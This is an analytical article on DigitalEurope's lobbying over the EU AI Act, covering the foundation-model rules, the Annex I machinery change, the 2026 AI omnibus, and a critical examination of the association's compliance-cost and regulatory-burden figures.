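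The case for regulating models also starts from what each company controls. A recruitment company that rents access to a model can test its own product and have a person review the rankings, but it usually cannot inspect the training data, retrain the model or protect the developer's servers against theft. If the model has a hidden bias, hundreds of products may inherit it, and only the developer can correct it at the source. Rules that apply only to recruitment, credit or policing would also not cover some dangers, such as a criminal asking a general chatbot for help with a cyberattack.

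DigitalEurope conceded part of this in its October paper, accepting that some risk management, data governance and cybersecurity were "essential" for foundation models, provided that the duties covered only risks within the developer's control. But it wanted the duties to be "high-level" and "indicative", and it opposed new transparency rules on copyrighted training data. The disagreement was therefore narrower than "uses, not technology" suggests. It concerned how many risks a developer can control and how binding the duties should be.

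On 23 November, Bonefeld-Dahl and the heads of 32 other associations signed a letter, published as DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023). They backed some member states' attempt to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. They also objected to stricter rules for a class of "high-impact" models, arguing that the concept "cannot be measured and is not future proof".

The negotiators created such a class anyway. Beyond transparency, the final Act added safety duties for models with "systemic risk", on top of the documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which can be measured at least roughly. But that number may not track danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. The second half of the letter's objection was the stronger one.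 By November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA was calling the threshold outdated (Euronews, 2025).

On 8 December 2023, Bonefeld-Dahl responded to the negotiators' deal with "We have a deal, but at what cost?" DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) said that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had turned the risk-based approach "on its head", and that companies would spend money on lawyers instead of engineers.

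"Last-minute" is a fair description only of the two-tier design. Parliament's version had included duties for foundation models since May, when Bonefeld-Dahl said it struck a good balance, and the December 2022 statement had already mentioned general-purpose AI. The Act kept its classification by use and added the model rules alongside it, so "on its head" is too strong. A small company that builds an ordinary product on someone else's model does not normally take on the developer's duties. The complaint about small software firms unused to product law is stronger, but it concerns the high-risk rules, which had been in the proposal since 2021.

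### From advice on the Act to proposals for changing it

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. In DIGITALEUROPE's *We have a European AI rulebook. What do companies do now?* (2024), Bonefeld-Dahl was "pleased to have one set of rules and not 27" and gave the EU five pieces of advice on what to do next:

- speed up the technical standards by drawing on existing international ones
- make compliance easy, with an online self-assessment portal and answers from authorities within three months
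- agree on common definitions with other countries
- increase investment and coordinate tax incentives
- sort out overlaps with other EU laws

Only the last of these might have required changes to legislation. Bonefeld-Dahl was particularly worried about health companies such as Corti, a Danish start-up whose voice recognition helps medical staff make urgent decisions, because they already had to follow strict rules.

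The standards then fell behind schedule. The Commission had wanted them by August 2025, but the group drafting them did not expect the first one before mid-2026, shortly before the high-risk duties were due to start.

The Commission was also changing direction. At a DigitalEurope conference in Brussels, the head of the Commission's digital department promised no new regulation from the department for five years, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. On 9 April 2025 the Commission published a plan for AI that made simpler rules a priority. DigitalEurope welcomed the plan in its release *Europe can be the AI Continent if we act now* (2025) and asked for "a leaner AI Act". Bonefeld-Dahl's quote in the release was mostly about public procurement and investment, with one line against wasting resources on bureaucracy.

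The detailed demands followed on 4 June in DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), which praised the Act as a global standard and then proposed more than a dozen changes. The high-risk duties would start only 12 months after the relevant standards came out. Companies would no longer register systems in a public database, and authorities would lose their right to see source code. The association also wanted to spare general-purpose models already on the market from most of the new rules until their developers changed them substantially. The first change on its list was to Annex I.

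### Annex I and "double" conformity assessment

Annex I lists EU laws that already apply to products such as machines, lifts and cars. When AI in one of these products counts as high-risk, how it is regulated depends on which of the annex's two sections lists the product's law.

For example, a factory robot might use an AI system to stop its arm when a worker comes too close. Machinery was originally in Section A, along with medical devices and radio equipment, so the robot's manufacturer had to meet both the machinery rules and the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Cars and aircraft are in Section B. For them, the Act's requirements take effect only when the Commission writes them into the law for that product, so the manufacturer still has one set of rules to follow.

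For Section A products, the Act required companies to have the AI requirements checked within the existing procedure for the product. Manufacturers called this double conformity assessment, which is slightly misleading because the Act did not require two separate inspections. DigitalEurope argued in October 2023 that the combined procedure would fail in practice. It said the testing bodies would need a new authorisation under the AI Act, and companies might face two sets of standards, two supervisors and two systems for reporting incidents.

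DigitalEurope cited some evidence of a bottleneck in June 2025. Only about 20 of the 44 bodies that check medical devices planned to seek the new authorisation, according to their trade association.

DigitalEurope proposed moving everything into Section B. The drawback is that a product in Section B has no AI-specific duties under the Act until the Commission writes them. DigitalEurope also wanted a guarantee that the new product rules would never go beyond the Act, which would have capped the requirements without setting a date for them.

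### The 2026 amendments

The AI omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would delay the high-risk duties but leave machinery in Section A. In the statement by DIGITALEUROPE (2025), Bonefeld-Dahl called the wider package "a first concrete step" and said it would be "key to refine how AI is treated for already regulated products". In December the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, in a separate package of health legislation. DigitalEurope took this as proof that the principle was right and should cover machinery too.

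By February 2026 the association feared that the delay would leave no room for anything else. The high-risk duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August, so Parliament and the Council had a strong reason to pass the omnibus quickly and with little debate. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper of 16 February, asked for the delay to be made a separate, fast-tracked law, noting that EU legislation had taken about 20 months on average in the previous Parliament. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), released the same day, Bonefeld-Dahl went beyond asking for technical repairs and called for "a serious political conversation" about whether the Act would "strengthen or constrain our economy", warning that rushing would "freeze unresolved problems for years".

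On 12 March, DigitalEurope made the same two demands in its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026): a separate delay, and Section B for all sectors that already had product safety rules. Another 44 European and national associations signed it, according to *45 Industry Associations Sign a Joint Statement to boost Europe's AI Competitiveness* (2026). Parliament was due to vote on its negotiating position later that month, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for Parliament's research service. Bonefeld-Dahl personally made a similar case for industrial AI, summarised in Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*.

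Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 6 May. They kept the delay and the other changes in one law, against DigitalEurope's advice. They moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, so the association's fear that speed would rule out any structural change was only partly right.

In DIGITALEUROPE's 7 May press release, *AI omnibus* (2026), Bonefeld-Dahl began her response with "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", a reference to Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report urged the EU to become more competitive. She credited legislators who "listen to industry", but said they had "dropped the ball" for makers of medical technology and connected devices.

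Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June. The law postpones the duties for high-risk AI. The Commission had proposed December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In February, DigitalEurope had asked legislators to fix those as the default dates. In 2023 the association had wanted at least 48 months to prepare, and August 2028 is exactly 48 months after the Act entered into force.

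EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives earlier deadlines of 2 August 2027 for national sandboxes and 2 December 2026 for providers to put labelling of AI-generated content in place. A new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent also starts in December 2026.

### What AI rules still apply to machinery?

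The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk, and the Commission can now add health and safety requirements for those systems under the EU's Machinery Regulation. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers at Taylor Wessing, write that manufacturers can rely on standards developed for the AI Act until those for the Machinery Regulation are ready. They also advise manufacturers to keep assessing risks against the current state of the technology, partly to avoid liability.

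The factory robot would then fall under one main rulebook instead of two, but the Commission still has to write the AI part. How much work this saves the manufacturer depends on what the Commission writes. If it copies most of the Act's requirements, the manufacturer will mainly avoid duplicate procedures.

The new powers cover health and safety but not fundamental rights, which the Act's high-risk rules also protect. This is close to what DigitalEurope wanted in 2023, when it called fundamental rights too "subjective" to assess the same way as product safety. Leaving them out probably matters little for a system that stops a robot arm.

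Medical devices, toys and lifts get weaker relief. Where their own laws contain AI requirements similar to the Act's, the Commission can limit how far the Act applies. The Commission must also publish guidance on complying at the lowest possible cost. Medical device companies may therefore face less duplication, but they are not yet exempt.

### How much did DigitalEurope get?

| DigitalEurope's demand | Result in June 2026 |
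| --- | --- |
| Move all products in Section A to Section B | Machinery moved; medical devices did not |
| Delay the high-risk duties | Granted |
| Pass the delay as a separate law | Refused |
| Abolish the registration of AI systems | Refused, even for systems that providers consider not to be high-risk |
| Loosen the "strictly necessary" test for using sensitive data to correct bias | Refused |
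| Allow 12 months' grace for labelling AI-generated content | Refused; the Commission had proposed six months and the law gives three |

DigitalEurope lost more of these demands than it won, but they were not equally important. The delay affects every company with a high-risk system, and the change to Annex I was at the top of the association's list. Companies got less time on labelling than the Commission had offered before the negotiations.

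Campaigners had concluded much earlier that industry was getting what it wanted. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposed changes to AI and data protection law with lobbying papers. *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026), by another campaign group, The Good Lobby, found close matches for seven of the eight changes examined. Two of the matches on the AI Act quote DigitalEurope's June 2025 paper, one on the delay and one on registration.

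The Commission's proposals on registration and delay did not exactly match DigitalEurope's requests. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration, while the Commission proposed ending it only for systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council then restored the duty to register. DigitalEurope had asked for a delay of 12 months after the standards were published, while the Commission proposed fixed dates that it could bring forward. The analysis also came too early to cover the association's clearest win, the moving of machinery, which the Commission had not proposed.

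In its February 2026 reply, DIGITALEUROPE did not dispute the similarities in wording. It said its work on the omnibus focused on "structural simplification" for industries such as machinery, health technology and energy. It also said its data protection proposals would clarify existing concepts without removing core safeguards.

The reply describes the Annex I campaign well, since a machine maker gains far more from that change than Google does. It is less accurate about the June 2025 paper as a whole, because exempting existing general-purpose models from most of the new rules would have helped the companies that develop them, including some of DigitalEurope's largest technology members.

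Even an exact match would not show that DigitalEurope caused a change, because others wanted the same things. EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025) reported that a federation of small businesses supported the delay. The German industry federation BDI also asked for a separate law on the delay in its *Digital fitness check*. Another association, the European AI Forum, claimed credit for the Commission's text in *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025), saying it included "many of the proposals we called for". The late standards were also a practical reason for a delay.

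The role of governments also makes it harder to trace changes to lobbying. In their own analysis, the campaigners say the German government backed one change, a limit on people's right to obtain their personal data, and they trace the idea to lobbying by Google. A government can take an idea from a company or reach it independently, and the final text may look the same either way. That example concerns data protection, so it does not show who persuaded negotiators to move machinery.

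DigitalEurope said in May that the machinery change reflected a key industry proposal, and pointed to the joint letter, which by then had more than 50 signatories. It had organised the letter and had been raising the problem since 2022, so it is reasonable to think it helped. But the letter also asked for the same treatment for medical devices, which the Commission supported too, and the negotiators left them out. DigitalEurope's lobbying alone cannot explain why the two were treated differently.

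## How strong is Bonefeld-Dahl's competitiveness case?

Bonefeld-Dahl's objections to the AI Act are part of a wider argument about why so few European technology companies grow large. Most of that argument is reasonable, but several of the figures she and DigitalEurope use to support it are not.

### Why companies struggle to grow in Europe

In a January 2026 op-ed, *Europe's problem is not tech innovation, it is scalability*, Bonefeld-Dahl argued that Europe has plenty of good technology companies but makes it hard for them to grow at home. The fullest version of the case is in DIGITALEUROPE's 2024 programme, *Winning the Tech Race*, which has a foreword by her.

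A Danish company that sells software to hospitals may face 27 sets of procurement rules and have to write 27 bids to reach the whole EU, while an American competitor starts with a much larger home market. Much of the cost of complying with a law is the same whether a company has ten customers or a thousand. Overlapping rules therefore do the most damage to companies that a divided market has already kept small, leaving them less money for engineers. Public buyers could help by ordering from these companies early. In April 2025, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) quoted Bonefeld-Dahl as saying that Europe had the talent and the companies but was missing "market demand".

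The rules do overlap in places, and some of the reporting they require seems redundant. DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025) describes a Dutch bank that must follow five partly overlapping cybersecurity frameworks. Under one of them, a single major incident can require up to 16 notifications with as many as 105 data points each, and staff upload every report by hand.

The 2024 programme combines cuts to regulation with public money and more common rules:

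- 80 amendments to 40 EU laws, including the AI Act
- a single EU regulation on public procurement, and a voluntary fund for joint defence purchases
- an optional European business code, or "28th regime", that companies could use across borders
- a quarter of the EU budget for digital projects, with 52 overlapping programmes merged into one framework
- at least €1 billion a year to help 40 to 60 companies scale up, along with coordinated tax credits

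In December 2025, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) added a call for more digital funding through the planned European Competitiveness Fund.

Much of this would mean more EU law, since one European rule would replace 27 national ones, which was also a reason for the AI Act. The scale-up money is modest, at roughly €17 million to €25 million per company, given that DigitalEurope wants it to cover late funding rounds, which are usually the largest.

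On sovereignty, DigitalEurope wants Europe to build its strength with allies, particularly the United States, rather than aim for self-sufficiency. Its 2024 programme would still let the European Investment Bank buy stakes in strategic companies that buyers from hostile countries might otherwise acquire. Working with allies suits the association's American members, but it also suits European exporters such as Nokia and Ericsson, which depend on open markets abroad.

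### How the emphasis changed

Regulation was a smaller part of the argument in *What can the EU leadership do to foster a harmonised digital single market?* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2019), which put investment first. Europe was investing a tenth as much in AI as the US and a sixth as much as China, and the EU planned to spend €9.2 billion on its main digital programme over seven years, compared with about €300 billion on farm subsidies. Bonefeld-Dahl warned against protectionism and asked the EU to use its existing laws, which member states were applying inconsistently.

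In 2021, Bonefeld-Dahl focused on the EU's pandemic recovery money, digital skills and faster networks. In *Time for Europe's industry to master its digital future* (2021), she wanted to hear "less about autonomy, and more about resilience", and preferred investment to "a raft of new obligations".

In a January 2026 op-ed, Bonefeld-Dahl put the cost of regulation at €500 billion a year and called for European solutions to protect airports, hospitals and energy networks. Its three main requests concerned data sharing, cloud contracts and cybersecurity, not the AI Act. Six weeks later, as negotiations on the AI omnibus approached, she devoted a separate op-ed to the Act.

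Investment became a main theme again in the autumn. In September, Tech.eu's *Tech leaders call for 25% of EU budget to secure Europe’s energy* (2026) reported that DigitalEurope also wanted electricity grid permits within 12 months. In October, Tech.eu's interview *DIGITALEUROPE* (2026) presented Bonefeld-Dahl's view that Europe's technology ambitions depend on what happens beyond policymaking, in investment, procurement, adoption and scale.

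Bonefeld-Dahl wrote in both 2019 and 2024 that only 8% of European SMEs trade across borders. Either the single market made no progress on this measure in five years, or the figure was out of date by 2024.

### What does the AI Act cost a company of 50 people?

In December 2023, DIGITALEUROPE put the cost for a 50-person SME at around €300,000. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, March 2026) put the initial cost for a company of that size at €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

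The lower figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues wrote for the Commission. The think tank CEPS, which carried out the study with two consultancies, later explained the main estimates in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The largest cost for a small company is a quality management system, the procedures it uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. Setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost another €71,400 a year.

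DigitalEurope's €300,000 figure falls within the cost range for setting up a quality management system, so that setup probably accounts for most of it. Only providers of high-risk AI need such a system, and the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. A company that already has one, or is launching its second product, would pay less.

This weakens the March op-ed in particular, because it is about makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment. Many sector-specific laws already require a quality management system, as Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out while arguing that the Act was too expensive. A medical device company would mostly have to extend its existing system. A start-up that screens job applicants is more likely to pay the full amount, but the op-ed contains no request for relief for such companies.

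Bonefeld-Dahl also wrote that the costs could take up to 40% of a small firm's profits. Mueller gave the same percentage in 2021 in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a release from the Center for Data Innovation, using the example of a business with a turnover of €10 million and compliance costs of €400,000. Voss used the same numbers and stated the profit margin that Mueller had left out, 10%, which gives a profit of €1 million.

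CEPS suspects that the €400,000 is the top set-up cost plus a year of maintenance. If so, the 40% applies only to the first year. Over five years, these costs average about €137,000 a year, or 14% of profits. With DigitalEurope's own figures of €319,000 at the start and €150,000 in each later year, the average is about 18%. That is still a heavy cost for a small company, and a start-up without profits still has to raise the money in the first year.

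### Where does the €600,000 come from?

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), the source cited for the higher figure, is based on interviews with 23 European organisations, ranging from five to about 4,000 employees. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems.

The study contains no estimate of €600,000. It reports three kinds of cost:

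- about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of management's time
- more than €200,000 for certification, according to one medical technology company
- €200,000 to €300,000 a year, according to companies in legal technology

Bonefeld-Dahl's reference note in the March op-ed lists €300,000, €200,000 and €100,000, which add up to the total. But these amounts come from different companies, and the legal technology firms' annual costs may well include their compliance staff, so adding the amounts together probably counts some costs twice. In the joint statement published a day earlier, DIGITALEUROPE explained the figure differently, as costs that the Commission's estimate of €319,000 did not fully capture. Kilian and colleagues themselves summarise the cost as €100,000 to €300,000 a year.

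DIGITALEUROPE made a stronger claim in May, after negotiators moved machinery to Section B. It said the change would save a typical SME up to €600,000 in "duplicative" first-year costs. This presents an inflated total as a saving, although the interviewees were estimating the cost of complying with the AI Act, not how much of that work repeated the machinery rules. Neither of the two largest amounts came from a machinery maker, and one came from the medical device sector, which stayed in Section A.

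Some duplication surely disappeared, but nobody has shown that this saved a typical company anything close to €600,000. The figure has spread anyway, and MyBusinessFuture, a German business site, gave it as the AI Act's cost for a mid-sized company.

### The €31 billion headline

The €31 billion figure appears only in the headline of the March op-ed, and the references don't give a source for it. Editors often write headlines, so Bonefeld-Dahl may not have chosen the figure.

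The number matches Mueller's 2021 estimate of what the Act would cost the European economy over five years, with the annual cost rising to €10.9 billion by 2025. Tech Monitor describes the Center for Data Innovation as part of a pro-industry American think tank, and Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, call it "a high-profile US lobbyist".

Mueller based the estimate on the CEPS study, but CEPS objected in September 2021 that the estimate "grossly exaggerates the cost". The study had found that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. According to CEPS, Mueller appears to have applied the 17% to all AI investment in Europe, although the study assumed that the Act would cover only 10% of systems. The 17% was also a maximum, for companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. A developer that normally checks its system's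 accuracy, for example, would have that cost even without the Act.

CEPS was defending its own work, but it was well placed to explain its figures. It also accepted that the real cost could be higher or lower than its estimate. Kilian and colleagues cite an assumption that 10% to 20% of AI companies produce high-risk systems, and doubling that share would roughly double the total cost. Even at 20%, four in five AI companies would not produce high-risk systems.

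The op-ed also contains a more defensible figure, €3.3 billion a year. Bonefeld-Dahl called this a DigitalEurope estimate, but in its September 2025 brief the association credits it to the Commission's supporting study and states the 10% assumption. Over five years it comes to €16.5 billion, about half the headline figure.

Bonefeld-Dahl also warned in March that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20%. In May, DigitalEurope cited Mueller's report for a similar figure. If Mueller again assumed that the costs fall on most AI investment, that forecast is too high for the same reason.

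### Does regulation cost €500 billion a year?

The regulation figure is the least reliable of the main figures, and it covers the whole EU economy, not only digital law. In a footnote to the January op-ed, Bonefeld-Dahl took the Draghi report's estimate of €150 billion for 2014 and increased it by 12% a year, which gives €522 billion after eleven years.

The 12% figure comes from DigitalEurope's *Membership Survey* (2025), in which 104 members of the trade association reported how their legal and compliance costs in Europe had changed over the previous year. Of these, 22% reported no increase, 37% an increase of 10%, 32% an increase of 20%, and 9% a larger one. The average is about 12%, but DigitalEurope applied this one-year figure from its own members to every company in Europe over a period of more than a decade.

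A year earlier, 109 members had reported that their costs rose by 13% over five years, or about 2.5% a year. The result depends almost entirely on which rate is used:

| Yearly growth since 2014 | Cost in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| 12%, from the 2025 survey | €522 billion |
| 3%, for comparison | €208 billion |
| 2.5%, from the 2024 survey | €196 billion |

Bonefeld-Dahl used both surveys in the March op-ed, citing a 13% rise over six years and, a few paragraphs later, the €500 billion figure. The two figures are consistent only if nearly all of the rise came in the last year, in which case 12% cannot have been the normal rate since 2014.

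The caveats also disappeared over time. In December 2025, DIGITALEUROPE wrote that the burden could exceed €500 billion "if that rate held". In January the figure appeared as the estimated burden, without that condition. In March the joint statement said the method adjusted the 2014 figure to "current economic scale", although the EU economy is nowhere near three and a half times its 2014 size.

A burden of around €200 billion would still be more than 1% of the EU's GDP, and worth reducing. For comparison, MyBusinessFuture reports that the Commission expects its digital simplification package to save about €6 billion in total by 2029.

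The same survey supports two other claims less well than it seems to. Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that only 8% of members felt positive about Europe's business outlook, down from 30% in 2023. The survey question was whether conditions had improved, and it covered the past five years in 2023 but only the past year in 2025. People are more likely to answer that little has changed when the period is a single year. The share who thought conditions had worsened fell to 45%, from 60% in 2024.

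DigitalEurope also said that European firms were "forced abroad", especially to the US, which 36% of respondents named as their fastest-growing market. But the 36% includes American companies naming their home market. Among the 32 European companies that answered, 28% chose the US and 44% chose Europe. Among the 29 American companies that answered, 55% chose the US. If four more of the European companies had chosen Europe, the shares growing fastest at home would have been about equal.

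### "No evidence of harm"

Bonefeld-Dahl opened the March op-ed by saying there was "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight". This refers to machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, though out of context it sounds like a claim about AI in general. Digital Watch's summary also makes the scope clear, and Bonefeld-Dahl later wrote that there had been "no red flags in these sectors to date".

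The op-ed cites no accident or incident data for this. A good safety record could mean that the existing rules are enough, as Bonefeld-Dahl argues. It could also mean that few of these products have used AI for safety functions so far, or that investigators have not recorded when AI was involved. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents would help show which explanation is right, but the high-risk rules for these products do not start until August 2028.

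The op-ed describes a factory where animals kept triggering the safety light barriers and stopping production at night. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but gave up after looking at the AI Act's requirements. This is a real loss, because the camera might have worked well. But if it mistook a person for an animal, the machine might keep running. Careful testing for that error is worthwhile under either set of rules, so the dispute should be about which law requires the test and how much paperwork comes with it.

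Other examples are weaker. Bonefeld-Dahl described a carmaker whose staff create about 300 AI apps a week, each of which might count as a new generative model. Adding company data or a different prompt to an app does not normally change the underlying model, so the problem seems to call for clearer guidance. In the September 2025 brief, DigitalEurope said a recruitment project ended because of a conflict between the AI Act and EU data protection law, as testing for bias required data on ethnicity. The Act does allow developers to use sensitive data to correct bias where strictly necessary, so the two laws do not completely contradict each other as the brief claims, although the condition is demanding.

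### How much of Europe's gap does regulation explain?

Some outside research supports Bonefeld-Dahl's emphasis. *Breaking Barriers, Boosting Growth*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, puts regulation "at the heart" of the problem. It notes that over 50 years the US built 241 companies worth more than $10 billion from scratch, while Europe built 14. It also cites an Amazon survey in which European businesses said compliance took 40% of their IT budgets. CCIA Europe's *Tech Founders Warn EU Digital Rulebook Is Slowing Innovation at Amsterdam Event* (2026) reported that 79% of European founders had felt a major impact from regulatory friction. Amazon and CCIA both have an interest in the answer. Asking founders about friction also doesn't show whether more capital would have helped them grow faster.

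The AI Act cannot have caused Europe's gap with the US, which existed before it. Bonefeld-Dahl was already describing a tenfold gap with US investment in AI in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act, and ECIPE's 50 years began long before any of the EU's digital laws. Regulation more broadly may have contributed over that time, particularly the national differences that keep companies small.

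The €3.3 billion estimate for the AI Act is less than half a percent of the €750 billion to €800 billion a year in extra investment that Draghi said Europe needs. It is also small next to DigitalEurope's figure of €60.2 billion a year for two cybersecurity laws. In March, Bonefeld-Dahl herself listed extremely high energy prices, scarce raw materials and American steel tariffs among the pressures on manufacturers, and amending the AI Act would change none of these.

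These totals can hide serious costs for individual companies, and they exclude projects that firms abandon. Still, they suggest that capital, energy and a divided market matter much more to Europe's position than the AI Act does. Bonefeld-Dahl's 2019 argument fits this evidence better than the March 2026 op-ed.

The narrower complaint about overlapping product rules has support from outside industry. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, also proposes moving from the logic of Section A of Annex I towards that of Section B. A 2025 policy brief of the same name presents simplification as clearer rules and fewer overlaps, "not as deregulation". One can therefore accept the case on Annex I without accepting the cost figures.

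### Can clear rules help companies?

A hospital buying an AI tool usually cannot judge how the developer trained and tested it, so it may choose a large supplier simply because the name is familiar. If a small company can show that its product meets a common standard, the hospital has a reason to consider it, and the company can use the same evidence in every EU country.

Kilian and colleagues found that established providers in healthcare and legal technology thought regulation could increase trust in their products, although newer companies worried more about barriers. Küsters, the digital expert at the German think tank cep, said in its *SMEs Worldwide Must Prepare Now for Europe's New Ambitious AI Regulation* (2025) that checking training data for bias will help small firms build better products in the long term. DigitalEurope itself said in December 2023 that the Act, "if done right",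 could encourage companies to use AI.

These are expectations, not measurements of what companies bought after the rules arrived. The benefit also depends on the technical standards being ready, and they were late. Kilian and colleagues recommended more time, money for small firms and practical guidance. The only change they proposed to the Act was to its deadline.

The US government temporarily cut off access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which may have added to the appeal of stable law. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) described legal stability as a possible European advantage and reported that Austria wanted to attract leading AI companies to the EU. But Europe also needs computing power, which depends on the investment Bonefeld-Dahl was already asking for in 2019, not on predictable rules.
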